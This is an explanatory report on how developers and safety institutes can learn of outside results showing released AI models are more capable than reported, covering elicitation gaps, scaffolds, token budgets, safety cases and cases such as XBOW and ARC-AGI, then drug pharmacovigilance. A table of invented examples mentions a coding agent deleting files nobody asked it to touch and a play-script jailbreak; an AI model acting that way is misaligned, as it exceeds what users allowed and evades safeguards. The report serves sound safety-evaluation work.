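# How developers and safety institutes can detect outside findings about the capabilities of released AI models

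## What a capability finding is and why it can come from outside the developer

A large AI model consists of numerical weights, which its developer sets during training and which normally stay fixed after release. Before release, the developer tests what the model can do and publishes some of the results. Other people then use the model, and occasionally someone gets it to do more than the published tests showed. A capability finding is evidence that a released model can do something its developer has not reported, or can do it better than the developer reported. Governments and companies rely on the published tests when they decide who may use a model and under what safeguards, so it matters whether such evidence reaches anyone who can act on it. A channel is a regular route by which the evidence reaches the developer or a government testing body.

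The finder, meaning the person or group that produces a capability finding, can be any of four kinds of party besides the developer. A safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a government body that tests advanced AI models. An evaluator is an outside body that tests models under an agreement with a developer or a government. One example is METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks. Independent researchers work with whatever access the public has and usually haven't promised anyone a report. Companies that build products on a model may spend months getting it to do one job well, and may prefer to keep the result to themselves.

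### Raising capability without training a new model

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected early examples of elicitation methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The models in those examples are now old, but the mechanisms are the same.

The method that needs the fewest resources is a better prompt. On school mathematics problems, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters (weights) gained more from a prompt that made it write out its reasoning than from a nearly ninefold increase in size. Tools also help by doing work that a model does badly. Toolformer, a model of under 7 billion parameters trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on mathematics.

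A scaffold, often called a harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When a scaffold let it test its code, reflect on failures and search among alternatives, GPT-3.5 did better on a programming benchmark than the larger GPT-4 did with an ordinary prompt. This took roughly 80 times as much computing per problem.

Fine-tuning is a short further round of training on selected data. It changes the model's weights, but takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. One group had small models write programming puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions that ran correctly. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model more than making it 22 times as large would have. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, but outsiders can fine-tune other models only if the developer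 offers a service for it.

What a model can do also depends on inference compute, the computing used to run a model rather than train it. A 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, a programming model, outperformed a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller one could generate a million candidate solutions per problem and the larger one only a thousand.

To put such gains on one scale, Davidson and colleagues asked how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach that score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. The gain was above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for some, while fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and they warn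 that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique looks good. When they rechecked step-by-step prompting on newer models, they found smaller gains. Many current models also reason at length and call tools as released, so the developer's own score now includes much of what looked like an additional gain in 2023.

### The elicitation gap

For one model and one task, the elicitation gap is

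G = S_best − S_dev

where S_dev is the score that the developer reported and S_best is the best score that anyone, the developer included, has reached.

In an invented example, a developer reports that its model solves 62 of 200 hacking exercises, or 31%. A university group writes a new scaffold, allows ten times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and solves 94 of the same 200, or 47%. G is then 47 − 31 = 16 percentage points. If nobody had beaten the developer's score, S_best would equal S_dev and G would be zero. G cannot be negative, and unless the developer's figure changes, it can grow but not shrink as more people try.

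Part of any measured gap may be due to chance. In the example, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points with 200 exercises, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a 16-point gap. With 20 exercises, the standard error would be about 15 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference. S_best also favours lucky runs because it is the highest score from anyone's attempts.

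Both scores should be reported with their test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about the configuration tested. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose how they obtained them.

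### What researchers have measured since 2023

An early experiment suggested that when a developer is competent, outsiders can add little to a model's capabilities. METR (2024) tested several agents (models that act through a scaffold) on 195 tasks. OpenAI's training after the initial run raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, but the further gain was too small to be statistically significant. METR cautioned, however, that dangerous capabilities may be less similar to the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, and that there may be more room for improvement on them.

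Later comparisons of scaffolds show much wider spreads. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on one programming benchmark under two scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on a set of general-assistant tasks and found that a single model's score varied by up to 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect; with them included, the spread for the same model is 14 points. The weakest scaffold also had a different browsing tool from the other two, and Starace ran the models with their built-in reasoning off, which may have left more room for a scaffold to improve scores.

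There is contrary evidence as well:

- METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds that their developers had tuned for their own models. Neither did measurably better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a run of three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, where the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in success and the choice of model 2.7%. This is less negligible than it sounds: if about half the runs succeed, 0.3% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation between scaffolds of nearly 3 points.
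- *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) objects that most comparisons rest on single runs, with no rerun to show how far scores move by themselves. It also cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

The elicitation gap is measured from the developer's score, and developers do not usually publish their worst attempt, so none of these spreads is an elicitation gap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that developers' own scores on a standard coding benchmark are 2 to 4 points higher than those of the best open-source scaffolds. G is therefore probably often zero on popular coding benchmarks. We can be less confident of that for tasks that no customer pays for.

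The evidence on inference compute is stronger. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised token budgets well beyond the usual published limits. Scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but by only 0.3 points on each of two other benchmarks, one medical and one in programming. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varies widely between models. The method was also lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, and in half the runs the model was told after each submission whether it was correct.

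The starting token budget explains much of this unevenness. On the programming benchmark, the usual budget was already about 16 million tokens, and nearly doubling it barely improved performance. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. An outsider with money to spend will therefore find a large gap only where the developer stopped at a low budget.

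Larger token budgets improve results most clearly on hacking tasks, perhaps because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked. AISI reports these results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Even very large budgets may not show the most a model can do. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

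Researchers disagree about whether the gap closes as models improve. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of an elaborate scaffold over a minimal one fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with its successor. Starace had predicted the same pattern but found the opposite on harder tasks, where Anthropic's most capable model gained the most. Task difficulty may explain the difference, since a strong model has little to gain on a benchmark it can mostly solve unaided. For inference compute, the AISI results suggest that the gap is widening, because newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones do.

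### Why outsiders can get further than the developer

A developer must test for many kinds of risk before a launch date with the staff it has. Evaluators also have limited time and staff. Starace notes that METR, in its main study of time horizons, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter work on the rest. After release, any number of people can work on the model for as long as it stays available.

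Some outsiders have equipment and knowledge that the developer lacks. For example, a security firm has its own attack tools and test networks, and a chemist knows which of the model's intermediate answers is wrong and how to ask again.

Cost is less of an obstacle to outsiders than one might expect. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit still cost only around $10 on average and never more than $60. A developer that wants a reliable score must run many tasks many times, which is expensive, but someone who cares about one task can pay for a hundred attempts at it out of pocket.

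Pre-release tests cannot include techniques invented after release. One developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits to extrapolating its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it worries about. That is sensible, but it is a forecast. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* expresses doubt that a developer can build a test that substitutes for the whole machine-learning research community.

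Developers still have advantages over outsiders because they hold the weights, can fine-tune without restriction and can switch off their own safeguards. METR had only OpenAI's public fine-tuning service in its 2024 experiment and thought that full access might have produced substantially stronger results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned in a call for research proposals that outside evaluators already face tight limits on access and that growing security requirements will tighten them further.

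### Findings, jailbreaks, flaws, misuse and incidents

Developers receive other kinds of bad news about released models, and these call for different responses. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of report | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | The model can do more than its developer reported | With a new scaffold, the model completes a network attack exercise that it failed in the developer's tests |
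| Jailbreak | Somebody can get past the model's refusals | A request in the form of a play script yields instructions that the model normally withholds |
| Behavioural flaw | The model tends to act badly under some condition | A coding agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch |
| Misuse report | A person is using the model to do harm | A bank traces fraudulent letters to one customer's account |
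| Incident | Harm, or a near miss, has occurred | An agent takes a clinic's booking system offline |

The distinction between a capability finding and a flaw follows an older one between ability and propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), drawing on 2023 work by Shevlane and colleagues, explains that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. A capability finding concerns only whether the system can complete the task, so the model need not have done anything wrong.

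Jailbreaks are easier to confuse with findings, because both often end with a model producing something alarming. A jailbreak report contains a capability finding if the developer has to revise its account of the model's abilities. If the developer had already measured the ability with refusals switched off, the jailbreak exposes a weak safeguard and S_best does not change. If the output goes beyond anything the developer had measured, the report contains both a jailbreak and a capability finding, and both should be logged. An incident or a case of misuse can also contain a finding, when the person responsible got the model to do something the developer had reported it could not do.

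### How a finding can undermine a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One common form, the inability argument, is that a model needs no special safeguards against a danger because it cannot do the dangerous thing even when testers try hard to make it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says the weak point of such arguments is that testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do.

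Suppose the developer in the earlier example had decided to strengthen its safeguards if the model scored 40% on the hacking exercises (the threshold T). The developer measured 31%, which left a margin of T − S_dev = 9 points, and released the model on that basis. The case for release holds as long as the elicitation gap is smaller than the margin. The university group's result puts the gap at 16 points, so the case fails, even though the weights are the same and the developer reported its tests honestly. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, which means starting protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one that causes concern. How large the buffer should be depends on how large elicitation gaps are in practice.

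A failed inability argument does not by itself mean the model is dangerous. The safety case may also rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring or limits on who gets access, and many findings will be too small to affect the safety case.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of such reasoning. METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessor, partly because it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at a 50% success rate, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The judgement also relied on what METR describes as assertions from OpenAI, including some about elicitation. METR allowed for further progress by extrapolating its trend aggressively over six months. Still, if an outside group got a time horizon well above 350 minutes from the same model on comparable tasks, METR's estimate would no longer support the judgement, and METR would have to ask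 whether its other evidence was enough.

Redwood Research proposes that developers forecast such improvements and then monitor them by applying new elicitation methods to a conservative stand-in for the model in use. Developers would still have to decide which new methods justify another round of tests. Open Philanthropy listed this question among the open questions for which it sought proposals, along with how to tell reliably that such an improvement had happened.

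## Cases in which outsiders got more from a model than had been reported

Since 2024, security companies, independent researchers and a chip maker have published scores well above those previously reported for the same models. The known cases come mostly from hacking exercises and abstract puzzles. In some, the earlier score came from the developer, and a higher score on the same tasks shows an elicitation gap. In others, it came from another outsider, so the higher score may only mean that the earlier tester got little out of the model, and the developer may already have known what it could do.

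### Results that beat the developer's account

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking exercises as its predecessor o3 and could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much stronger hacking performance in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. They work for XBOW, which sells automated security testing. Its platform supplies tools designed for language models and runs teams of specialised agents directed by a central program. When GPT-5 replaced the platform's mixture of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models, the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the agent succeeded against nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

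XBOW kept its scaffold and changed the model, so that 24-point rise is not an elicitation gap. OpenAI and XBOW also used different tasks, but their findings do conflict on how GPT-5 compares with o3. OpenAI saw little difference between the two, while XBOW had got little out of o3 and found GPT-5 the best model it had ever used. This conflict would justify a closer look, but nobody outside XBOW can rerun its private benchmark, and the company was advertising a product. De Moor and Ziegler do not dispute OpenAI's results. They quote the system card's warning that its scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. The warning was correct, but it did not include an estimate of how much higher the scores could go.

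The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because everyone attempts the same tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the official scoring on 120 puzzles that it does not publish. The foundation is an outsider, but it notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have all reported ARC-AGI results in their model cards, so its figures usually serve as the developer's too.

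On 20 November 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a start-up called Poetiq announced a system that used the model. By 9 December, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), ARC Prize had verified its score at 54%, while the score for Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, was 45%. Poetiq did not retrain anything. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes a controlling program that has the model propose an answer, criticise it, refine it and check it. On 120 puzzles, a 9-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, so the score alone is weak evidence that Poetiq got more from the model. The difference in cost is more persuasive, since Poetiq spent $30.57 per puzzle, compared with $77.16 for Google's system.

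In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), independent researcher Johan Land reports scoring 72.9% when the best standalone model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2%, a lead that chance is unlikely to explain. His program collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, some from reasoning in text, some from pictures of the grids and some from code. Three judging runs then read all the reasoning together and choose two answers to submit. On puzzles that the models fail individually, the right answer is often in the minority, and on the public puzzles the judges recovered seven more solutions than a majority vote would have. Land built the program over several months with help from AI coding tools, and a run cost $38.99 per puzzle.

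Land's system combined models from OpenAI and Google, so his score does not measure either company's elicitation gap. A developer that tests only its own model would not see such a result. His paper also lists Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model at 54.0%. ARC Prize's review of 2025 put the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, at only 37.6%, so the 54.0% is almost certainly an outsider's result, from Poetiq's system, that was attributed to the bare model within two months.

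### Results that beat another outsider's figure

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models had a long way to go before they did well on them. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, reran two categories of the tests in a scaffold called Naptime, which gave models tools, room to reason and up to 20 attempts. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.05 to 1.00 in one category and from 0.16 to 0.76 in the other. Their summary compares the 0.76 with an earlier score of 0.24, which was not GPT-4 Turbo's.

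Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt, which helps show where the gains came from. In the category where the model reached 1.00, twenty attempts with the old prompt scored 0.20, while a single attempt in the new scaffold scored 0.71, so most of the gain came from the scaffold. In the other category, the scaffold's contribution is less clear, because a more consistent way of registering success had already doubled the single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 without it. Some tasks also had an unintended easy solution, and after the team removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The disagreement between Meta and Google shows that Meta's test conditions held GPT-4 Turbo back, but it doesn't show what OpenAI, which built the model, knew. Glazunov and Brand also thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could matter in a security researcher's daily work.

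Later that year, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at the research group Palisade reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that they had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of hacking exercises at high-school level. They compared this with 29% from Google DeepMind, 40% from the benchmark's creators and 72% from a more recent project. These results came from different models and task lists. For example, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 tasks, and the benchmark's creators tested GPT-4 on all 100. Palisade left out 15 tasks that it considered unworkable, and counting them as failures would reduce its 95% to 81%.

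Palisade's own runs offer a better comparison. With the basic set-up and one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks. With more tools, better prompts, more turns and five attempts, it solved 79 without help from any other model. Letting another OpenAI model, o1-preview, do the planning added the final two. The team could not determine whether some answers had been in the training data. When it had an agent submit answers without doing the exercises, the agent got nine right, seven of them so quickly that the team thought those tasks were simply easy. But nine tasks are far too few to explain a gain of 53.

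A much larger discrepancy concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without rules or stated goals. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the model 30.16% on 24 July 2026, its release day. That was a record, although the testing window was so short that ARC Prize tried only one reasoning setting. Several outside groups then reported perfect or nearly perfect scores with the same model:

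- *Tycho*'s approach was to let the model write a program that simulates the game and test it against what actually happens. *Tycho* (2026) reports 100.00 for both Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
- NVIDIA added a lasting memory and a supervising process that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. Its system completed all 183 levels and scored 100.00.
- Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler arrangement, with a searchable log of past moves and basic file and programming tools. The model wrote 734 scripts over the course of the games.

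However, ARC Prize's 30.16% comes from games it keeps private, while the outside scores come from the 25 public games. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of what its system added. A fairer baseline is the public-game results under the official harness, where AI models had together solved six of the 25 games by late July, according to The Decoder. The outside systems solved all 25. Anyone can practise on the public games, so some of the improvement may come from tuning a scaffold to them.

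A tester can also exceed its own earlier figure. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its hacking tasks, and the roughly sevenfold rise in time horizon described earlier came from lifting that limit. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do, but it keeps the limit because recent models succeed so often without it that their time horizons cannot be calculated.

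This result is easier to anticipate than the others. In its joint work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

p(B) ≈ p(B₀) + b · log₂(B / B₀)

where p is the success rate, B the token budget, B₀ a smaller budget that has already been tried and b the gain per doubling. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Those budgets are about 4.6 doublings apart, so b is about 5.4 points. If a developer's threshold for stronger safeguards were 20%, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens. A developer that tests at several small budgets can therefore make a rough forecast of what a richer outsider will get. It will be only rough, because AISI considers its samples too small for precise success rates and does not know whether the pattern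 holds outside hacking tasks.

### When the developer has the higher figure

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* disputed the low score that an outside tester, ARC Prize, had reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, as it does in its own products. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

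In a reply included in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet agreed to accept general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. In September, ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% for one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. With reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7% in the second harness. The tests used the unpublished games, so practice on the public ones cannot explain the 37-point difference between the harnesses.

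OpenAI published the 99.9% in its own launch announcement, so none of this is a capability finding. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

The episode also shows how easily a careless search could record a false finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Decoder's headline that Sol had overtaken Opus 5 has a similar flaw, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private ones. Sol itself scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the private ones (7.8%) under the standard harness.

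### Which channel would have caught each case, and how soon

Most of these results first appeared outside preprint servers. XBOW and NVIDIA published on company blogs, and Project Zero on its team's blog. Poetiq announced its result and then appeared on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Land's paper, dated 3 February 2026, describes his system as already top of the leaderboard, but it reached a preprint server only in June. Anyone watching the leaderboard would have known of the result about four months before the preprint appeared. *VISTA* (2026), which describes another system with a perfect score on the public games using Opus 5, appeared as a preprint in October, but NVIDIA had already cited its results in a post that FullStack, a software company, dates to 21 August.

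Preprints can still be quick. *Tycho* is dated July, which would put its result within about a week of Opus 5's release. But a preprint's date is that of its first version, and the authors may have added the Opus 5 figure in a revision. Palisade's result is the only case here that a search of preprints alone would have found about as early as any other search.

The delays are short because outsiders usually build on existing systems or methods. XBOW swapped GPT-5 into an agent it was already running. Land had developed his method on earlier models before GPT-5.2 existed. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5.2 came out, Poetiq put it into its existing system without special training or model-specific adjustments and scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *Kepler* (2026), a later system for ARC-AGI-3, uses mechanisms that two earlier teams had released. A developer could keep a list of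 such scaffolds and run each new model in the public ones before release. It could also give the owners of private scaffolds early access. OpenAI may have given XBOW early access to GPT-5.5, since XBOW (2026) published its results for the model on the day it came out.

A developer that searches once every three months will learn of a published result about six weeks late on average. Poetiq, XBOW and NVIDIA all produced their results in less time than that. Searching monthly cuts the average delay to about two weeks. A reporting programme could cut it further, because finders know their results before they publish them. Palisade's scores rose steadily over weeks of work, and XBOW had seen its benchmark score jump before it repeated the test on live targets. The AISI case needs no channel to government, since the finder was a safety institute, but the developers depend on AISI to tell them.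 AISI and Irregular date the change to models released in November 2025, and AISI's wider public warning came in early July 2026, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

Developers and safety institutes should also keep searching for outside findings about a model after its successor is released. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes an automatic method that lets an agent revise its own memory, skills and tools. The method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 43.3 to 77.5 in the month that the model's successor, Opus 5, came out.

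These channels help little if the developer has not said how it tested its model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their elicitation methods, but it found no mention of such methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. An outsider who gets a high score from one of those five companies' models cannot tell whether the developer had tried the same method.

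OpenAI's exchange with ARC Prize is the only known public response from a developer in these cases. Some developers may have re-tested their models privately.

### What a list of published cases leaves out

All these cases are on the list because somebody chose to publish them. XBOW, Poetiq and NVIDIA had products or reputations to promote, and the ARC benchmarks offer a public leaderboard and prizes. People who tried a new scaffold and gained nothing had little reason to write it up, so the gains here are larger than a typical attempt would produce. Some large gains may also be missing, because criminal groups and companies with a commercial advantage to protect have strong reasons to keep quiet. None of the cases concerns biology or chemistry, where a responsible finder might withhold the result.

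The delays are also biased toward short ones. A model released three months ago can only have produced findings with delays of under three months, and slower findings will appear later. The cases therefore show that large gains can appear within days, but not how often they occur or how long the average finding takes to surface.

In the table, delays run from the model's release unless it says otherwise.

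| Model and task | Earlier figure | Later figure | Delay | Where the result appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Beat the developer's account** | | | | |
| GPT-5, hacking | About equal to o3 (OpenAI's tasks) | 79% (XBOW's tasks, so not comparable) | 8 days | Company blog |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | 45% (Google's Deep Think) | 54% (Poetiq) | 2 days; verified within 3 weeks | Company announcement, then leaderboard |
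| GPT-5.2 combined with other models, ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 72.9% (Land) | Under 2 months | Leaderboard; preprint server four months later |
| **Beat an outsider's figure** | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.05 and 0.16 (Meta) | 1.00 and 0.76 (Glazunov and Brand) | About 2 months after Meta's paper | Team blog |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 (Palisade's basic set-up) | 79 of 85 (Palisade's improved set-up) | Nearly 7 months; about 4 from the August 2024 version that Palisade tested | Preprint |
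| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% (ARC Prize, private games) | 100% (NVIDIA, public games) | 4 weeks; perhaps 1 week for *Tycho* | Company blogs, preprints and public code |
| Recent frontier models, hacking time horizon | About 2 hours (AISI, 2.5 million tokens) | About 14 hours (AISI, 50 million tokens) | Up to 8 months | Institute's website |
| **Not an outside finding** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (ARC Prize, standard harness) | 99.9% (ARC Prize, harness with OpenAI's memory features) | Same day | ARC Prize's website and OpenAI's launch page |

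## How drug and device regulators learn of problems after approval

Regulators approve medicines based on trials they know are incomplete, then rely on doctors, patients and manufacturers to report what the trials missed. This work is called pharmacovigilance. An AI developer is in a similar position, because it releases a model after limited tests and other people soon learn more about it. Drug regulators have spent decades making decisions from scattered reports, and European device regulators go further by requiring manufacturers to search for problems themselves.

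### What approval trials miss

Rare harms escape notice because trials are too small. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients and its manufacturer tests it on 3,000. The chance that the trial includes even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%

The manufacturer would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of liver failure. One case would still prove little, because some people develop liver failure without taking the drug.

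A trial that lasts a year cannot reveal a harm that takes three years to develop. Trials also tend to leave out pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, all of whom may take the drug once it is on sale. Doctors may also prescribe it for conditions it was never tested on. The EU's main medicines law, *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), therefore requires governments to collect reports of harmful reactions from unapproved uses as well as approved ones.

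### How a report about a drug leads to a decision

The process usually starts with a spontaneous report, in which a patient or health professional tells the manufacturer, a regulator or a regional centre about a harmful reaction in someone who took the drug. Reports from clinical trials and other organised studies follow separate rules. The current definitions are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU in March 2026. ICH is an international council that sets common standards for drug regulation. Under the guideline, a reported reaction counts as a suspected reaction even if the person reporting it doesn't claim that the drug caused it.

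A valid report needs at least four elements:

- a suspected reaction, or another observation such as an overdose or a medication error
- a suspect drug
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter

"Identifiable" means only that the report has enough information to show that a real person exists. A patient's age, sex or initials is enough, and a reporter may remain anonymous to the regulator. A social media username alone is not enough, nor is a statement that "twenty patients" fell ill. These requirements help keep out invented cases, let the company ask further questions, and make it easier to spot two reports of the same case. If an element is missing, the company must try to obtain it.

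Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a company has 15 days to report a suspected serious reaction to its drug from anywhere in the world, and 90 days to report a non-serious one from within the EU. National authorities have the same deadlines for reports that reach them first. The international guideline requires the 15-day deadline only for reactions that are both serious and unexpected, and leaves the others to regional law. A reaction is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life, or leads to a hospital stay or lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's official product information does not mention it, or describes it as milder or different in kind. If the company is unsure, it must treat the reaction as unexpected. Unexpected reactions are the nearest medical equivalent of capability findings, since whether something counts as either depends on what the maker has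 already disclosed.

The deadline runs from "day zero", the day when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, first has enough information to see that the four elements are present. New medical information about the case sets a new deadline for a follow-up report, but correcting the company's own mistake does not.

Some of these details may soon change. The European Parliament approved new medicines rules on 25 November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028.

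European reports go into one database, EudraVigilance, where manufacturers can also see the reports that authorities have received. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026, it began replacing them with one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which publishes reports in real time rather than quarterly.

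A shared database reveals patterns that no single doctor or company could see, but it also collects duplicates. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or several companies may each submit the same published case. European law requires companies and authorities to work together to find these duplicates.

**Detecting signals.** A signal is information suggesting a new problem that is strong enough to justify investigation. EMA divides the work on signals into detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action. Staff can detect a signal by reading unusual cases, but with millions of reports they also need statistics. One common statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all other drugs:

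PRR = (a / n) / (b / m)

Here a is the number of reports that name both the drug and the reaction, n is the number of all reports about the drug, and b and m are the corresponding counts for other drugs.

Suppose the database holds 400 reports about a drug, 20 of which name a certain reaction, and 20,000 reports about all other drugs, 200 of which name it. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.8, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. If there were only 20 reports about the drug and one named the reaction, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from about 0.7 to 34.

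The ratio shows that the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about this drug. It does not show that patients on the drug face five times the risk, because neither 400 nor 20,000 is a number of patients. The ratio would be the same whether ten thousand people had taken the drug or ten million.

Regulators can compare a reaction's share of the reports about one drug with its share of the reports about other drugs. If 20 of a drug's 400 reports mention the reaction, or 5%, and the share for other drugs is 1%, the ratio is 5. A high ratio does not show that the drug caused the reaction. A heart drug will attract reports of heart attacks because the people who take it already have heart disease. Press coverage of a suspected reaction also prompts more people to report it. Duplicate reports can inflate the ratio too. If 8 of the 20 reports were duplicates, the true ratio would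 be about 3. The ratio also depends on the drug's other reports. If doctors stopped reporting its familiar headaches and the total fell from 400 to 200, the ratio would double to 10 although the reaction had not become more common.

The same arithmetic can hide a real problem. Suppose a lawsuit over a different drug prompts 2,000 reports, 800 of which list the same reaction. The comparison group now has 1,000 such reports out of 22,000, or 4.5%, and the ratio for the first drug falls to 1.1.

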